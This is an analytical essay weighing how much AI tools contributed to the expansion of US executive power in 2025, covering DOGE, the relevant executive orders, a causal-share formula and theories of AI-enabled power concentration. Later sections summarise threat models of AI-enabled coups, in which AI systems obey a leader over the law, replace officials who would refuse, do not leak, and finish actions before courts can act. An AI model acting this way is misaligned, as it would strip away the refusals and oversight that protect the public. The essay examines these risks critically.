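# How much of the 2025 expansion of US executive power was enabled by AI

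## What happened to US executive power in 2025, and where does AI come in?

In 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term, the US executive branch cut its staff, cancelled contracts and grants, and expanded immigration enforcement. The White House also tightened its control over agencies that had long worked at a distance from it, and agencies began to pool records they had kept apart. Much of the cost-cutting ran through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created by executive order on his first day back in office and which Elon Musk initially led. DOGE's staff used artificial intelligence to look for things to cut, as Mansfield reported in *More than a year after Elon Musk's departure, DOGE formally shuts down*, and officials elsewhere in the government also used AI tools. People disagree about how much those tools contributed to the president's gain in power,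 and about how to describe that gain.

### Two descriptions of the same year

The critics' description borrows the term "executive aggrandizement" from political science. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) uses it for elected leaders weakening the checks on their own power one by one, through institutional changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge them. Aggrandizement is slower than a coup, keeps the same leader in office and works through legal channels. For Bermeo, its defining feature is that the changes are made by some sort of vote or by the legal decree of a freely elected official, so the leader can present them as the result of a democratic mandate. The main example is Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won elections, passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years, and in 2010 won a referendum that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen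 judges on the Constitutional Court.

Turkey's leaders did this without language models, as did the leaders in Bermeo's other cases, which all predate 2016, so aggrandizement does not need AI. At most, AI could have made the American version larger, faster or harder to undo.

The fullest attempt to apply the term to the United States came in August 2025 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Carrier and Carothers (2025), in *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, placed the administration's project at three levels:

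- Within the executive branch, Trump dismissed seventeen inspectors general (the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies), fired the heads of the offices that protect whistleblowers and police ethics rules, and made civil servants easier to fire.
- Over other parts of government, the administration resisted court orders, withheld money that Congress had appropriated, and put pressure on states that opposed its policies. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found three violations of the 1974 law that limits a president's power to hold back such money.
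- Over society, Trump sued news organizations, signed orders restricting law firms whose lawyers had worked on cases against him or his allies, and sought to require proof of citizenship from voters.

Carrier and Carothers then compared the United States with Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Turkey. They found the American case unusually fast but, so far, less severe than most of the others, because Trump had not rewritten the constitution or restructured the courts. They also found it unusually concentrated on the first level, which they explain by the powers available to him. Viktor Orbán's party held 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and could change the constitution. Trump could not, and an American president can do most by order inside the executive branch. That branch also holds the personnel files, contracts and databases, which partly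 explains why AI tools are used there.

Carrier and Carothers include no AI tools among the actions they list at the three levels. This is weak evidence that AI was unimportant, since they were cataloguing what the administration did and had little reason to ask how its staff did the work. They also acknowledge that some observers read the politics differently and think American institutions are proving largely resilient.

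Supporters of the administration start from the Constitution, which vests the executive power in a single president. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025) applies this argument to bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and which Congress partly insulated from the president. These agencies issue rules that cost billions of dollars, but voters do not elect the people who run them. On this view, if the president cannot supervise those people, no elected official can, so bringing the agencies under presidential control makes the government more accountable. Supporters add that Trump campaigned on cutting government and won. A White House spokesperson quoted in NewsOne's *Elon Musk's Ill-Fated DOGE Endeavor Officially Over* called this "a clear mandate to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse".

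This kind of support also came from outside the administration. Truth on the Market's *Accountability Comes to the Independent Agencies* welcomed the prospect of less regulation and greater regulatory consistency. *Trump's New Executive Order Targets Independent Agencies*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, called the implications "extremely promising" but warned of new vulnerabilities.

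The president's election doesn't settle which description is right, because Bermeo's definition already assumes an elected leader. But supporters can fairly reply that if every lawful act of an elected president who keeps a campaign promise counted as aggrandizement, the word would cover ordinary government. The two sides mainly disagree about whether checks such as inspectors general and independent commissions protect the public from the president or are themselves beyond the public's control. Both describe a president with more direct control over the executive branch at the end of 2025 than at the beginning, so one can ask what AI contributed without first deciding whether the change was good.

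### The main acts of 2025

- January 20: Trump created DOGE by an order that the Federal Register printed as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). On the same day, in the White House's *Protecting the American People Against Invasion* (2025), he made the "total and efficient enforcement" of the immigration laws federal policy. That order, Executive Order 14159, also called for more immigration officers and more detention space.
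- January 28: The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, offered most full-time federal employees pay and benefits until September 30 if they resigned. OPM's *Original Email to Employees* (2025) asked anyone who wanted the offer to reply with the word "Resign".
- February 11: Trump told agencies to prepare "large-scale reductions in force" and to hire no more than one person for every four who left, in an order that appears in the Federal Register as *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025).
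- February 18: Independent agencies came under White House review. Under the order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025) in the Federal Register, they had to submit significant regulations before publishing them, and the president's and attorney general's readings of the law became binding on every executive branch employee. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy was exempt.
- February 26: Trump gave every agency head 30 days to review existing contracts and grants and, where the law allowed, to end or change them. The Federal Register carries this order as *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025).
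- March 20: With the White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025), Trump directed agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records, and to obtain data from state programs that receive federal money. The stated purpose was to find overpayments and fraud.
- July 4: Trump signed a budget law with a very large sum for immigration enforcement. Axios' *How the GOP spending bill will fund immigration enforcement* (2025) put it at more than $100 billion through September 2029 for border enforcement and for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the country. ICE's annual budget had been about $8 billion. Just Security's *Big Budget Act Creates a 'Deportation Industrial Complex'* counted more broadly and arrived at more than $170 billion over four years.

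More than 260,000 federal employees had left by the end of 2025, according to a budget office count reported in People Matters' *After a year of federal workforce cuts, Elon Musk's DOGE shuts down*. Trump exempted immigration enforcement and law enforcement from the hiring limit, the layoffs, and the review of contracts and grants, so those functions could grow while others shrank.

The money for immigration enforcement also came through a different process from the cuts. Congress voted for it, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes, as the American Immigration Council's *What's in the Big Beautiful Bill?* (2025) explains. The president therefore gained this capacity with the legislature's consent, at least from the majority party.

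Artificial intelligence does not appear in the orders on DOGE, staff cuts, independent agencies, contracts and grants, or the pooling of records. The orders get their force from the president's authority over people who work for him. But they created a great deal of clerical work, often with a short deadline, such as reviewing an agency's contracts and grants within 30 days or combining databases with different formats. This work is an obvious place to look for any difference AI made.

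### How DOGE began and ended

Trump renamed the US Digital Service, a technology unit created under Barack Obama, as the US DOGE Service and put it under an administrator who reported to the White House chief of staff. Inside it he set up a temporary organization due to close on July 4, 2026. Every agency had to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Agency heads had to give the central office "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. The stated purpose was to modernize federal technology and software.

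The February orders turned that access into influence over staff and money. If an agency's DOGE team leader thought a career vacancy should stay empty, the agency could not fill it unless the agency head overruled the team leader. Agency heads also had to consult the team leader when reviewing contracts and grants. On paper, the agency head still had the final say on both.

Trump had named Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy to lead DOGE together. Ramaswamy left almost immediately to run for governor of Ohio, and Musk left in May 2025 when his 130 days as a temporary government employee ran out, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Initiative Shuts Down*.

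When DOGE ended depends on what counts as DOGE. In November 2025, OPM director Scott Kupor said "That doesn't exist" when speaking of DOGE, and Reuters' *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025) reported that it had disbanded. The Washington Examiner's *DOGE closes eight months early, but principles remain 'alive and well'* noted that Kupor then complained that Reuters had spliced his remarks to get a headline, though he did not deny the closure. The following month, two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that DOGE was still at work. DOGE formally ended on the planned date. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) recorded a claimed saving of $215 billion, far short of the original goals; Musk had at first spoken of $2 trillion.

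Even the lower figure is doubtful. People Matters noted that the Government Accountability Office and other organizations could not fully verify it. Mansfield cited a USA Today review which found that 30 percent of the contracts DOGE ended had already been paid, so ending them saved virtually nothing. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told Congress that there were no plans for a final report. Such a report might have shown which methods staff used to find particular cuts. Without one, outsiders have to work this out case by case.

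### The tools, and which of them are AI

Four kinds of software recur in accounts of the year, and they differ a good deal in how they work.

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. An official can paste in a description of a contract, ask whether the work is essential, and get back a yes or no with a paragraph of reasons. Because nobody has to define "essential" first, the tool is quick to set up, but its answers are hard to audit. Rewording the prompt may change the answer, and the reasons can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong.

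Keyword search is far older and needs no AI. Someone draws up a list of words, and the computer returns every document that contains one of them. The same list always gives the same results, but the search ignores meaning, so "equity" returns a grant on racial equity and also one on home equity loans.

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for faces already on file. It returns the closest candidates, usually with a score, and someone has to decide how close a match must be to count. A blurred photograph makes errors more likely, and if the person is not on file, the closest match will be somebody else.

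Software that joins databases links records about the same person in different files, such as tax and benefits files. Computers have done this routinely for decades when both files contain Social Security numbers. If either file lacks them, the software has to estimate from names, birth dates and addresses whether two records belong to the same person. Some products use machine learning (methods that infer patterns from examples) to do this.

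Most people would call language models and present-day facial recognition AI, but not keyword search or an ordinary database join. The boundary is loose, though. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, and a fairly simple scoring formula might qualify. A company can also add a language model to a database platform and sell the whole product as AI, even when the software joins the data by conventional means. People on every side have reasons to use the label, since it can make a cost-cutting program sound modern and objective, or sinister. When journalists report that officials "used AI" to pick cuts, the officials may have used a language model to assess each document, a word list, or a spreadsheet with a chatbot attached, and these would support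 quite different conclusions about what AI contributed.

On the AI-driven reading, AI caused a material part of the executive's gain in power in 2025. On the ordinary-power reading, the gain came from law, money, personnel and political will, and AI was incidental or only a label.

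## What would it mean for AI to have enabled a gain in power?

There is a lot of room between those two readings. A tool can contribute to a result in at least five ways.

In the weakest case, AI is only a label. Officials pick the contracts to cancel from an ordinary spreadsheet but credit an "AI-powered review" in the press release, and without the AI only the press release would change. AI is a convenience when an employee saves an afternoon by drafting termination letters with a chatbot, but the same letters would have gone to the same firms on the same day without it. It is an accelerator when a language model sorts a thousand contract summaries over a weekend, and staff would have picked the same contracts but taken a month. AI increases the scale of what an office can do when the staff could read only 2,000 of its 10,000 files, but with a model the office gets through all of them and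 cancels contracts it would never have reached. Finally, AI can be a necessary condition. An officer who photographs a stranger who won't speak, and wants a name before the stranger walks off, needs facial recognition, because no number of clerks could compare the picture with millions of others in time.

Which of these roles AI plays depends on the particular act. Facial recognition may be necessary to identify that stranger but only a convenience in arresting someone whose address is already on file. Even when it is necessary, it is not sufficient, because the officer also needs the legal authority to make an arrest. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) also distinguishes necessary from sufficient causation, and derives both from the probability of an event in the real world and its probability in a hypothetical world without the suspected cause.

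The best-known philosophical account of causation, David Lewis's, also relies on a comparison with a world without the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, for Lewis, a cause makes a difference to what would otherwise have happened. American courts apply a similar "but-for" test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man had died after taking heroin along with several other drugs. The experts agreed that the heroin contributed to his death, but could not say whether he would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough under a law about deaths that "result from" a drug, and used a baseball game to explain why. If the first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, the win resulted from the home run, but it would be odd to say so if the team won 5–2.

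The prosecution wanted a looser test, under which a cause need only contribute to the result, but it could not tell the Court how large the contribution had to be. Claims that AI "played a role" in the events of 2025 have the same weakness. They can be true even if the events would have happened without AI, just as a solo home run contributes to a 5–2 win that the team would have had anyway.

### A measure and an invented example

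Let P1 be what the executive achieved with AI, P0 what it would have achieved without AI, and B the level it started from, all in the same unit. AI's share of the gain is then

share = (P1 − P0) / (P1 − B)

The denominator is the whole gain, and the numerator is the part that would be missing without AI. If an agency could search 10 databases in January and 30 in December, and would have reached 25 without AI, the share is 5/20, or 25 percent. If AI was only a label or a convenience, P0 equals P1 and the share is zero. If AI was a necessary condition for the gain, P0 equals B and the share is 100 percent. The share can be negative, for example if a tool's mistakes lead a court to throw out decisions that would have stood if staff had reviewed them carefully by hand.

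The following example is invented. An office wants to cancel 1,000 grants and has cancelled none so far, so B is zero. With AI it finishes in three days. By hand it manages 50 a day and needs 20 days. If nobody intervenes, all 1,000 grants are gone within the month either way, and AI's share of the total is zero. Now suppose that a court halts the work after 14 days and leaves the completed cancellations in place. By hand the office would have reached only 700, so the share is (1,000 − 700) / 1,000, or 30 percent. An earlier halt raises it further:

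| Court halts the work after | Cancelled with AI | Cancelled by hand | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1,000 | 150 | 85% |
| 5 days | 1,000 | 250 | 75% |
| 10 days | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 14 days | 1,000 | 700 | 30% |
| 20 days, or never | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

The tool is equally fast in every row. Its speed matters when checks are slow, because a fast office can finish before a check arrives, while a slow one would still be working. If no check ever arrives, the slow office eventually finishes too. The same software can therefore merely speed up the work in one agency but increase how much gets done in another, depending on how soon somebody sues and how quickly a judge rules.

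The result also depends on when one stops counting. Epidemiologists face the same problem when an exposure brings on a disease that the patient would have developed later anyway. In *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, Gatto and Campbell (2010) distinguish cases in which an exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did from the smaller group in which the disease would not otherwise have occurred by the end of the study. With a halt at 14 days, 300 of the hypothetical cancellations belong to that smaller group. Most of the other 700 happened sooner than they would have by hand, which may matter a great deal to a laboratory that had to dismiss its staff in March, but they don't add to the final count.

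### Why nobody can observe P0

The example stipulates that P0 is 700. In real cases, we can never observe the same unit both with and without the cause, which *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. If an agency used a language model in March 2025, we cannot observe what it would have done that month without one.

Holland describes two ways around this. One is to assume conditions stay constant. If the same staff cancelled 50 grants a day by hand in February, perhaps they would have kept up that pace in March. The other is to average over many cases, comparing offices that had the tool with offices that did not. Both rest on assumptions nobody can fully test. The February staff may have been in no hurry, and the first offices to adopt AI may have been those whose leaders most wanted to cut.

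Economic historians have studied a similar question for sixty years, with much better data. In 1964 Robert Fogel asked how the American economy would have developed without railways. He concluded that they were not absolutely necessary and that their effect on the growth of national output was under 3 percent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1993) highlighted this result when he won the Nobel prize in economics. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, revisited the question with county-level data and found far larger gains. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* (2023), Fogel's method implies that US productivity in 1880 would have been about 3 percent lower without railways, while Hornbeck and Rotemberg's implies 25 percent.

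Much of the gap comes from what each method counts. Fogel looked mainly at what shippers saved by using rail instead of waterways. Hornbeck and Rotemberg added the business that railways brought to places where monopolies and scarce credit had held down production. An estimate of AI's contribution that counts only the hours it saved clerks would resemble Fogel's, and could miss things that officials attempted only because AI had made them easy.

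It is also possible to overstate AI's share by assuming that officials without AI would have continued at 50 grants a day. They might have borrowed staff from another office. At 100 a day, they would have finished all 1,000 grants in ten days, before the court's order, and AI's share would fall back to zero. Or, if they didn't much care which grants they cut, they might have ended whole programs with a single letter, without reading the individual grants. An estimate of P0 has to account for these other methods that determined officials might have used.

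### Several causes, each enough alone

Suppose the office has both a language model and a keyword list, and either alone would have flagged the same 1,000 grants in time. Removing just one would change nothing, so the formula gives each a share of zero. Yet without both, the office would have to read the grants by hand and would cancel only 700 before the court stepped in.

When either of two causes would have been enough to produce an outcome, philosophers call it overdetermination if both operate and preemption if one acts first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates preemption with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back. The first assassin killed the dictator, who would have died anyway. A language model that sorts grants while a keyword list sits unused is like the first assassin. It can be true that AI selected the grants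 even if it made no difference to how many were cancelled. The selection matters to a grantee who wants to know whether a person read the file. But the difference in outcome matters more for judging whether the executive gained power through AI, and it makes sense to consider what would have happened without the model, without the keyword list, and without both.

The opposite problem arises when a result requires several causes together, because their shares can then total more than 100 percent. In the example with the 14-day halt, AI's share is 30 percent. The presidential order that told the office to cut has a share of 100 percent if nobody would have cancelled anything without it, so the two shares total 130 percent. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, discusses a closely related formula that epidemiologists use for diseases. He notes that the fractions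 for separate causes usually total more than 100 percent, because preventing any one of several jointly necessary causes would prevent the case. A 30 percent share for AI therefore means that 30 percent of the gain would have been missing without AI. All of the gain could still have depended on political decisions, so the share for politics is not limited to the remaining 70 percent.

### Counting cuts and counting power

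The example counts cancelled grants because they are easy to count. Power is harder. If a judge later restores all 1,000 grants and the money flows again, the office made 1,000 cuts and may have gained no lasting power at all. AI's share of the cuts could be large while its share of the lasting gain is undefined, because there is no gain to divide. (A reversed cut can still leave something behind, if the grantee has closed in the meantime or other grantees have learned to keep quiet.)

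Some changes that barely affect a count of cuts may last much longer than the cuts themselves. A commentator in Tech Policy Press pointed out that court orders were bringing fired staff back, but that the administration could also replace the officials who must approve access to data for it to be legal. Replacing one such official counts as a single dismissal but may open an entire agency's records.

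Power concentration here means a small group's gain of control over decisions that used to need many people's consent or cooperation. By that definition, AI could matter even if the number of cuts stays the same. When twenty employees must each read and sign off on fifty grants, any of them can object, stall or call a reporter, but those opportunities mostly disappear if two people can do the work with a language model. The formula still applies, but it has to measure something like the number of decisions that the leadership can carry out without anyone else's agreement, which no agency publishes.

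### What "without AI" takes away

AI's share also depends on which tools are removed in the "without AI" case. Suppose the invented office could cancel 200 grants a day with a keyword search. It would finish in five days, well before the court acts on day 14. If the office keeps the keyword search, P0 is 1,000 and AI's share is zero. If it loses the search too, the staff are back to 50 a day and AI's share is 30 percent.

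Levine gives an extreme example of an overly broad definition. Counting everyone over the age of 15 as "exposed" would let a researcher attribute 100 percent of breast cancer to the exposure without learning anything about its causes. A definition of AI that included every database and word list would similarly inflate AI's share of the events of 2025. A more useful comparison is with a 2025 without language models, facial recognition or other machine learning, but with keyword search and ordinary databases.

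Levine also argues that such a fraction means little unless one can specify an intervention that would remove the cause and leave everything else alone. A law passed in 2024 that banned AI from federal offices would have given DOGE months to hire readers and write conventional software. A server failure on the morning of a deadline would have given it no time to do either, so AI's share would look larger. For most of 2025, the right comparison seems to fall between these two cases, with the same people, orders and deadlines, but with officials who know they have to manage without AI.

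### AI as an idea

AI could also have contributed less directly, because officials who believe that machines will soon do a job may eliminate it before any machine does it. In February 2025 a government official who was tracking Musk's team told the Washington Post that its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) repeats the remark and notes that spokespeople for the White House and DOGE did not respond. The remark is one unnamed person's account of other people's intentions. The political scientist Henry Farrell also argues, in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, that speculation about future AI was one of many overlapping causes that helped inspire the project.

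Private companies provide better evidence that expectations alone can change staffing decisions. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that firms are cutting jobs in anticipation of what AI might do. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) cites a survey of 1,006 executives in which only 2 percent of organizations had made large cuts tied to AI they had put in place, while almost 60 percent had reduced or frozen hiring because of gains they expected. A Gartner survey of 350 executives likewise found companies cutting staff whether or not their AI was producing returns (Fortune, 2026). However, executives may blame AI for layoffs they wanted anyway, and a government with a campaign promise to keep has motives that a company lacks.

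Under the formula, the tool and the belief are separate causes. If every language model had been removed from federal offices in March 2025, officials would still have held the belief they had formed the year before. Cuts based on that belief would have gone ahead, so the tools' share of them would be zero. Estimating the belief's share would require knowing whether the same officials would have cut as deeply if they had expected to need the staff again.

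## Who says 2025 shows AI concentrating power, and how is it supposed to work?

The most detailed theories of how AI could concentrate power are about systems more capable than any that existed in 2025. The writers who cited DOGE as an example while it was happening made shorter arguments with less evidence, and two of the earliest essays appeared three weeks after the inauguration. None of these writers said what we should have seen in 2025 if AI was already concentrating power, so we have to infer that from each theory.

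### Replacing the people a ruler depends on

Even a dictator needs many people to cooperate. Rob Wiblin made this point when he interviewed the researcher Tom Davidson for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, saying that Vladimir Putin cannot collect Russia's taxes or hold the army's guns himself. Sometimes people refuse to cooperate. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where officers who had taken power in a coup eventually handed it back because so much of society was unhappy with how the country was run.

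In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar asked what would happen if AI could do these people's jobs. The process they describe could begin innocently, with a government automating some of its work to save money or improve services. Somebody then has to decide what the system does when the law and the leader's orders conflict, and the leader has a strong incentive to push for a system that obeys him. If he succeeds, that system replaces officials who might have resisted. In one scenario, a popular president deploys AI across the executive branch with only minimal legal checks built in. Officials resign in protest, but the president was replacing them anyway, and the courts let the plan go ahead.

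Forethought also warns that somebody could secretly build AI systems to serve one person, or that a small group could keep the best systems to itself. Exclusive access might also help with executive aggrandizement, for instance if the systems were used to find weak points in constitutional law.

Forethought says all of this depends on AI "much more advanced" than existed at the time, meaning systems that surpass top human experts at skills like public administration, persuasion and hacking. By that account, 2025 could show at most an early and partial version of the process.

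In a partial version, some offices would have a few loyal people and some software doing work that used to need the cooperation of hundreds. The president would also have less reason to care who held the remaining jobs. But the administration cared a great deal, as its dismissals of inspectors general and other watchdogs show. Leaders took control of bureaucracies this way long before AI. Still, firing people could be the first step in replacing them with software, so the dismissals are weak evidence either way until we know who or what did the work afterwards.

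Rulers depend on other people most of all for military force, and that dependence was still fully in place. Davidson describes American soldiers as strongly opposed to breaking the law, and says that Trump ran into friction when he wanted their help against protests. He also told AXRP in August 2025 that many commentators saw democratic backsliding in the United States, but he mentioned this alongside Hungary and Venezuela as a reason to worry about elected leaders "even before bringing AI into the picture". He treats the American events as part of the baseline, and AI as something that could make such attempts easier.

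### Five mechanisms that need only existing tools

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argued that AI will concentrate power in the presidency through five mechanisms, none of which requires superhuman AI. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who used to work at the Justice Department, gave this as a lecture in October 2025. He says the capabilities are "doable with today's tools", but then adds that they are certainly achievable within the next few years. The mechanisms could have been at work in 2025 only if the tools available that year were already good enough.

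Four of them extend what a president can do. Presidents get exceptional powers in an emergency, and courts seldom interfere, but emergencies used to end. If AI lets hostile states attack power grids and banks continually, the emergency never ends and neither do the powers. (When Rozenshtein wants a current example of emergency power, he cites Trump's tariffs, which Trump justified by trade imbalances and not by anything to do with AI.)

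Law enforcement has never had the staff to pursue every violation, and Congress set harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors would let most minor cases go. Software that found every visa overstay and drafted the paperwork would remove that leniency without any change in the law, and the total punishment would far exceed what Congress intended.

A president could also flood the public with AI-written messages tailored to each reader, because the First Amendment doesn't limit the government's own speech. In national security, AI that even its designers can't explain would operate inside programs that are already secret. Ashley Deeks, another law professor, calls this a "double black box".

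The fifth mechanism is control over the president's own staff. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. One person can't supervise nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies could check every memo against it, and it could generate a presidential "opinion" on a wetlands rule the president had never heard of. Lawyers have argued for two centuries about the unitary executive, the theory that the president should control everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein argues that nobody could have put it into practice until now.

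| Mechanism | What one would expect to see in 2025 if it was already at work | Rozenshtein's main illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent emergency | A president declaring an emergency over an AI-enabled attack | An invented attack on infrastructure |
| Near-total enforcement | Cases growing much faster than staff, many of them trivial | An imagined system that flags every visa overstay |
| Information dominance | Vast numbers of government messages tailored to individuals | An invented scandal in 2027, and a Chinese company's propaganda system |
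| Secrecy around military AI | Very little, since the programs are classified | An invented cyber operation |
| Presidential preferences throughout the bureaucracy | Agencies checking drafts and staff against a model of the president's views | DOGE's use of AI on federal employees' emails |

Only the last row contains an American event from 2025. According to Rozenshtein, DOGE used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to sort replies to the January resignation offer, and later used AI to judge whether employees' work was essential based on their accounts of their week. He argues that software that can do this can also look for loyalty or dissent. That may be true, but it is a claim about what DOGE could have done next. Sorting the replies was also easy, because OPM had asked people who wanted the offer to answer with a single word.

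Rozenshtein has better evidence that existing tools can get through a lot of work. He says 20 people with AI now do what used to take 2,000 in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that analyzes video. Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition to police, has more than 60 billion images. But after finding people, the government still has to arrest them, detain them and give them a hearing. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) pointed out that immigration courts had a backlog of millions of cases while the government was firing immigration judges. Unless officials found a way around the hearings, flagging more cases would only add to the backlog.

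### Would the president actually gain control?

Rozenshtein suspects that the friction presidents complain about is part of what prevents tyranny, so he rejects the argument that software would improve democracy by making executive branch staff carry out the president's program. As he lays it out, the argument is that voters elect the president to run the branch, and it draws on the Supreme Court's observation that the whole nation elects only the president and vice president.

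Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, made a similar forecast shortly before joining the White House. *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute paper by Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, quotes him as writing that managers would be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents ask how high. Ball thought this might make the unitary executive far more achievable by the end of Trump's term. This is a prediction about 2029, so it is not evidence about 2025.

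Rozenshtein imagines the president's views flowing down through many copies of a model. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects the bigger change to come from information flowing up to a single model in the Oval Office. The model would draw on classified and unclassified data from across the government, perhaps with a separate agent for each department, and advise the president directly. Few rules would bind it, because most limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president legally need not follow. The Fourth Amendment and the law on presidential records would still apply. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, thinks such a model is inevitable but does not exist yet. If one had existed in 2025, outsiders would have struggled to tell, because they would have seen only a president making more decisions on more subjects.

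Farrell and Shalizi doubt that reports would flow up or orders down so smoothly. In China, senior officials have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the provincial officials have responded by manipulating the figures. If leaders come to rely on language models for reports about their subordinates, the subordinates can write flattering documents for the models to read. Orders face a different problem, because agencies constantly have to weigh goals that share no common scale, as the War Production Board did when it traded military needs against civilian ones in the 1940s. A language model will answer if asked to balance such goals, but there is no general way to measure how good its answer is. Farrell and Shalizi add that Trump's goals are especially hard to aim at because they keep changing.

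Rozenshtein's remedy would be to periodically show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct the model. That could work on subjects the president already has views about, but those are where he needs the model least. Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI might still strengthen the people at the top, depending on details that nobody knows yet. At least one official has been trying something similar to what Rozenshtein described. Farrell and Shalizi cite a 2026 report that a defense undersecretary wants Pentagon staff to have AI agents check proposed actions against the national defense strategy.

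Half a year after the lecture, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, conceded that AI had "yet to fundamentally transform" the executive branch, whether because of the limits of the technology, bureaucratic inertia or something else. They still hold that many of the trends in Rozenshtein's lecture are achievable with existing systems. Both claims can be true, because an agency can own a capable tool and barely use it, but AI could have added to someone's power in 2025 only if it was used. The concession deserves some weight because all three are trying to raise the alarm.

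They also expect AI to favor the president over Congress, because data centers and software are easier to bring under one person's control than a large number of skilled people are. The executive has a single head who can decide to do this, while Congress has hundreds of members who disagree.

O'Keefe and colleagues then name four ways in which AI officials could weaken checks:

- They would have no career, conscience or fear of prosecution to make them refuse an unlawful order.
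- They wouldn't leak, as the people did who exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib.
- They could finish the job before a court had time to step in.
- They could act online without anyone being able to trace the act to the government.

Refusals and leaks remain a problem for a president until the human officials are gone. Speed can matter while they are still at work, as it did for the hypothetical grant office that raced to act before a court order. Speed is therefore the danger on this list most worth looking for in the 2025 cases.

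### The writers who pointed at DOGE

Twenty days after Trump created DOGE, Salvaggio (2025), in *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, called AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses". For example, an administration that openly wants to close an office has to win an argument about whether the public needs it. If the administration says instead that AI can do the office's work, people argue about whether the software is good enough and lose sight of whether the public needs the office. Salvaggio calls the result a coup because many of the decisions at stake, above all how to spend public money, belong to Congress.

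For this to work, the software only has to seem plausible until the staff have left. The agency then loses their knowledge, and whoever writes the chatbot's instructions can turn the agency to a new purpose. If the system later breaks down, the government depends on the companies that know how to fix it.

Some of what officials said fits this account. Salvaggio quotes Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer running a technology unit at the General Services Administration, who told his team that a shrinking government still had many programs to run and that this was a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". But if AI was the excuse, officials should have cited it publicly, and they mostly gave other reasons. Trump didn't mention AI in his orders on the cuts, and the administration could justify them by citing waste, fraud and an electoral mandate, without promising that AI would take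 over the work.

In Salvaggio's argument, belief in AI contributed to the executive's gain in power even if the tools themselves did not. Confirming this would require finding a cut that officials could not have got away with unless people had believed AI would fill the gap. Salvaggio, writing in early February, had no such example.

The next day, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warned in The Atlantic about replacing civil servants with AI. They argued that career civil servants are so numerous, and stay so long, that a president's orders often have little effect until the staff change what they do. If AI did their jobs, a president could steer a welfare program toward one group, or an enforcement agency away from a favored company, by editing a prompt. Forethought made much the same argument two months later, though not in response to DOGE.

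Most of the essay is about what might happen next. Schneier and Sanders suggest that Trump's purge "might be the last time" a president has to replace people to change what the government does, which implies that he still had to in 2025. They also acknowledge that a new government could use AI to carry out its voters' wishes faster, which is close to how the administration's supporters would describe its aim.

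The later essay on Schneier on Security, from September, describes Musk's vision for DOGE as having more to do with consolidating power than with benefiting the public. But it finds few successful examples of automation, and it blames the aims of the people in charge rather than the technology. In one plan that would have given AI a large role, DOGE intended to use a tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Such a job doesn't strictly need AI, since Ireland has revised its statute book in a nonpartisan way with people doing the reading, but AI could speed it up enormously. The essay describes only what DOGE intended, however, and the plan adds nothing to a president's power until somebody repeals the rules.

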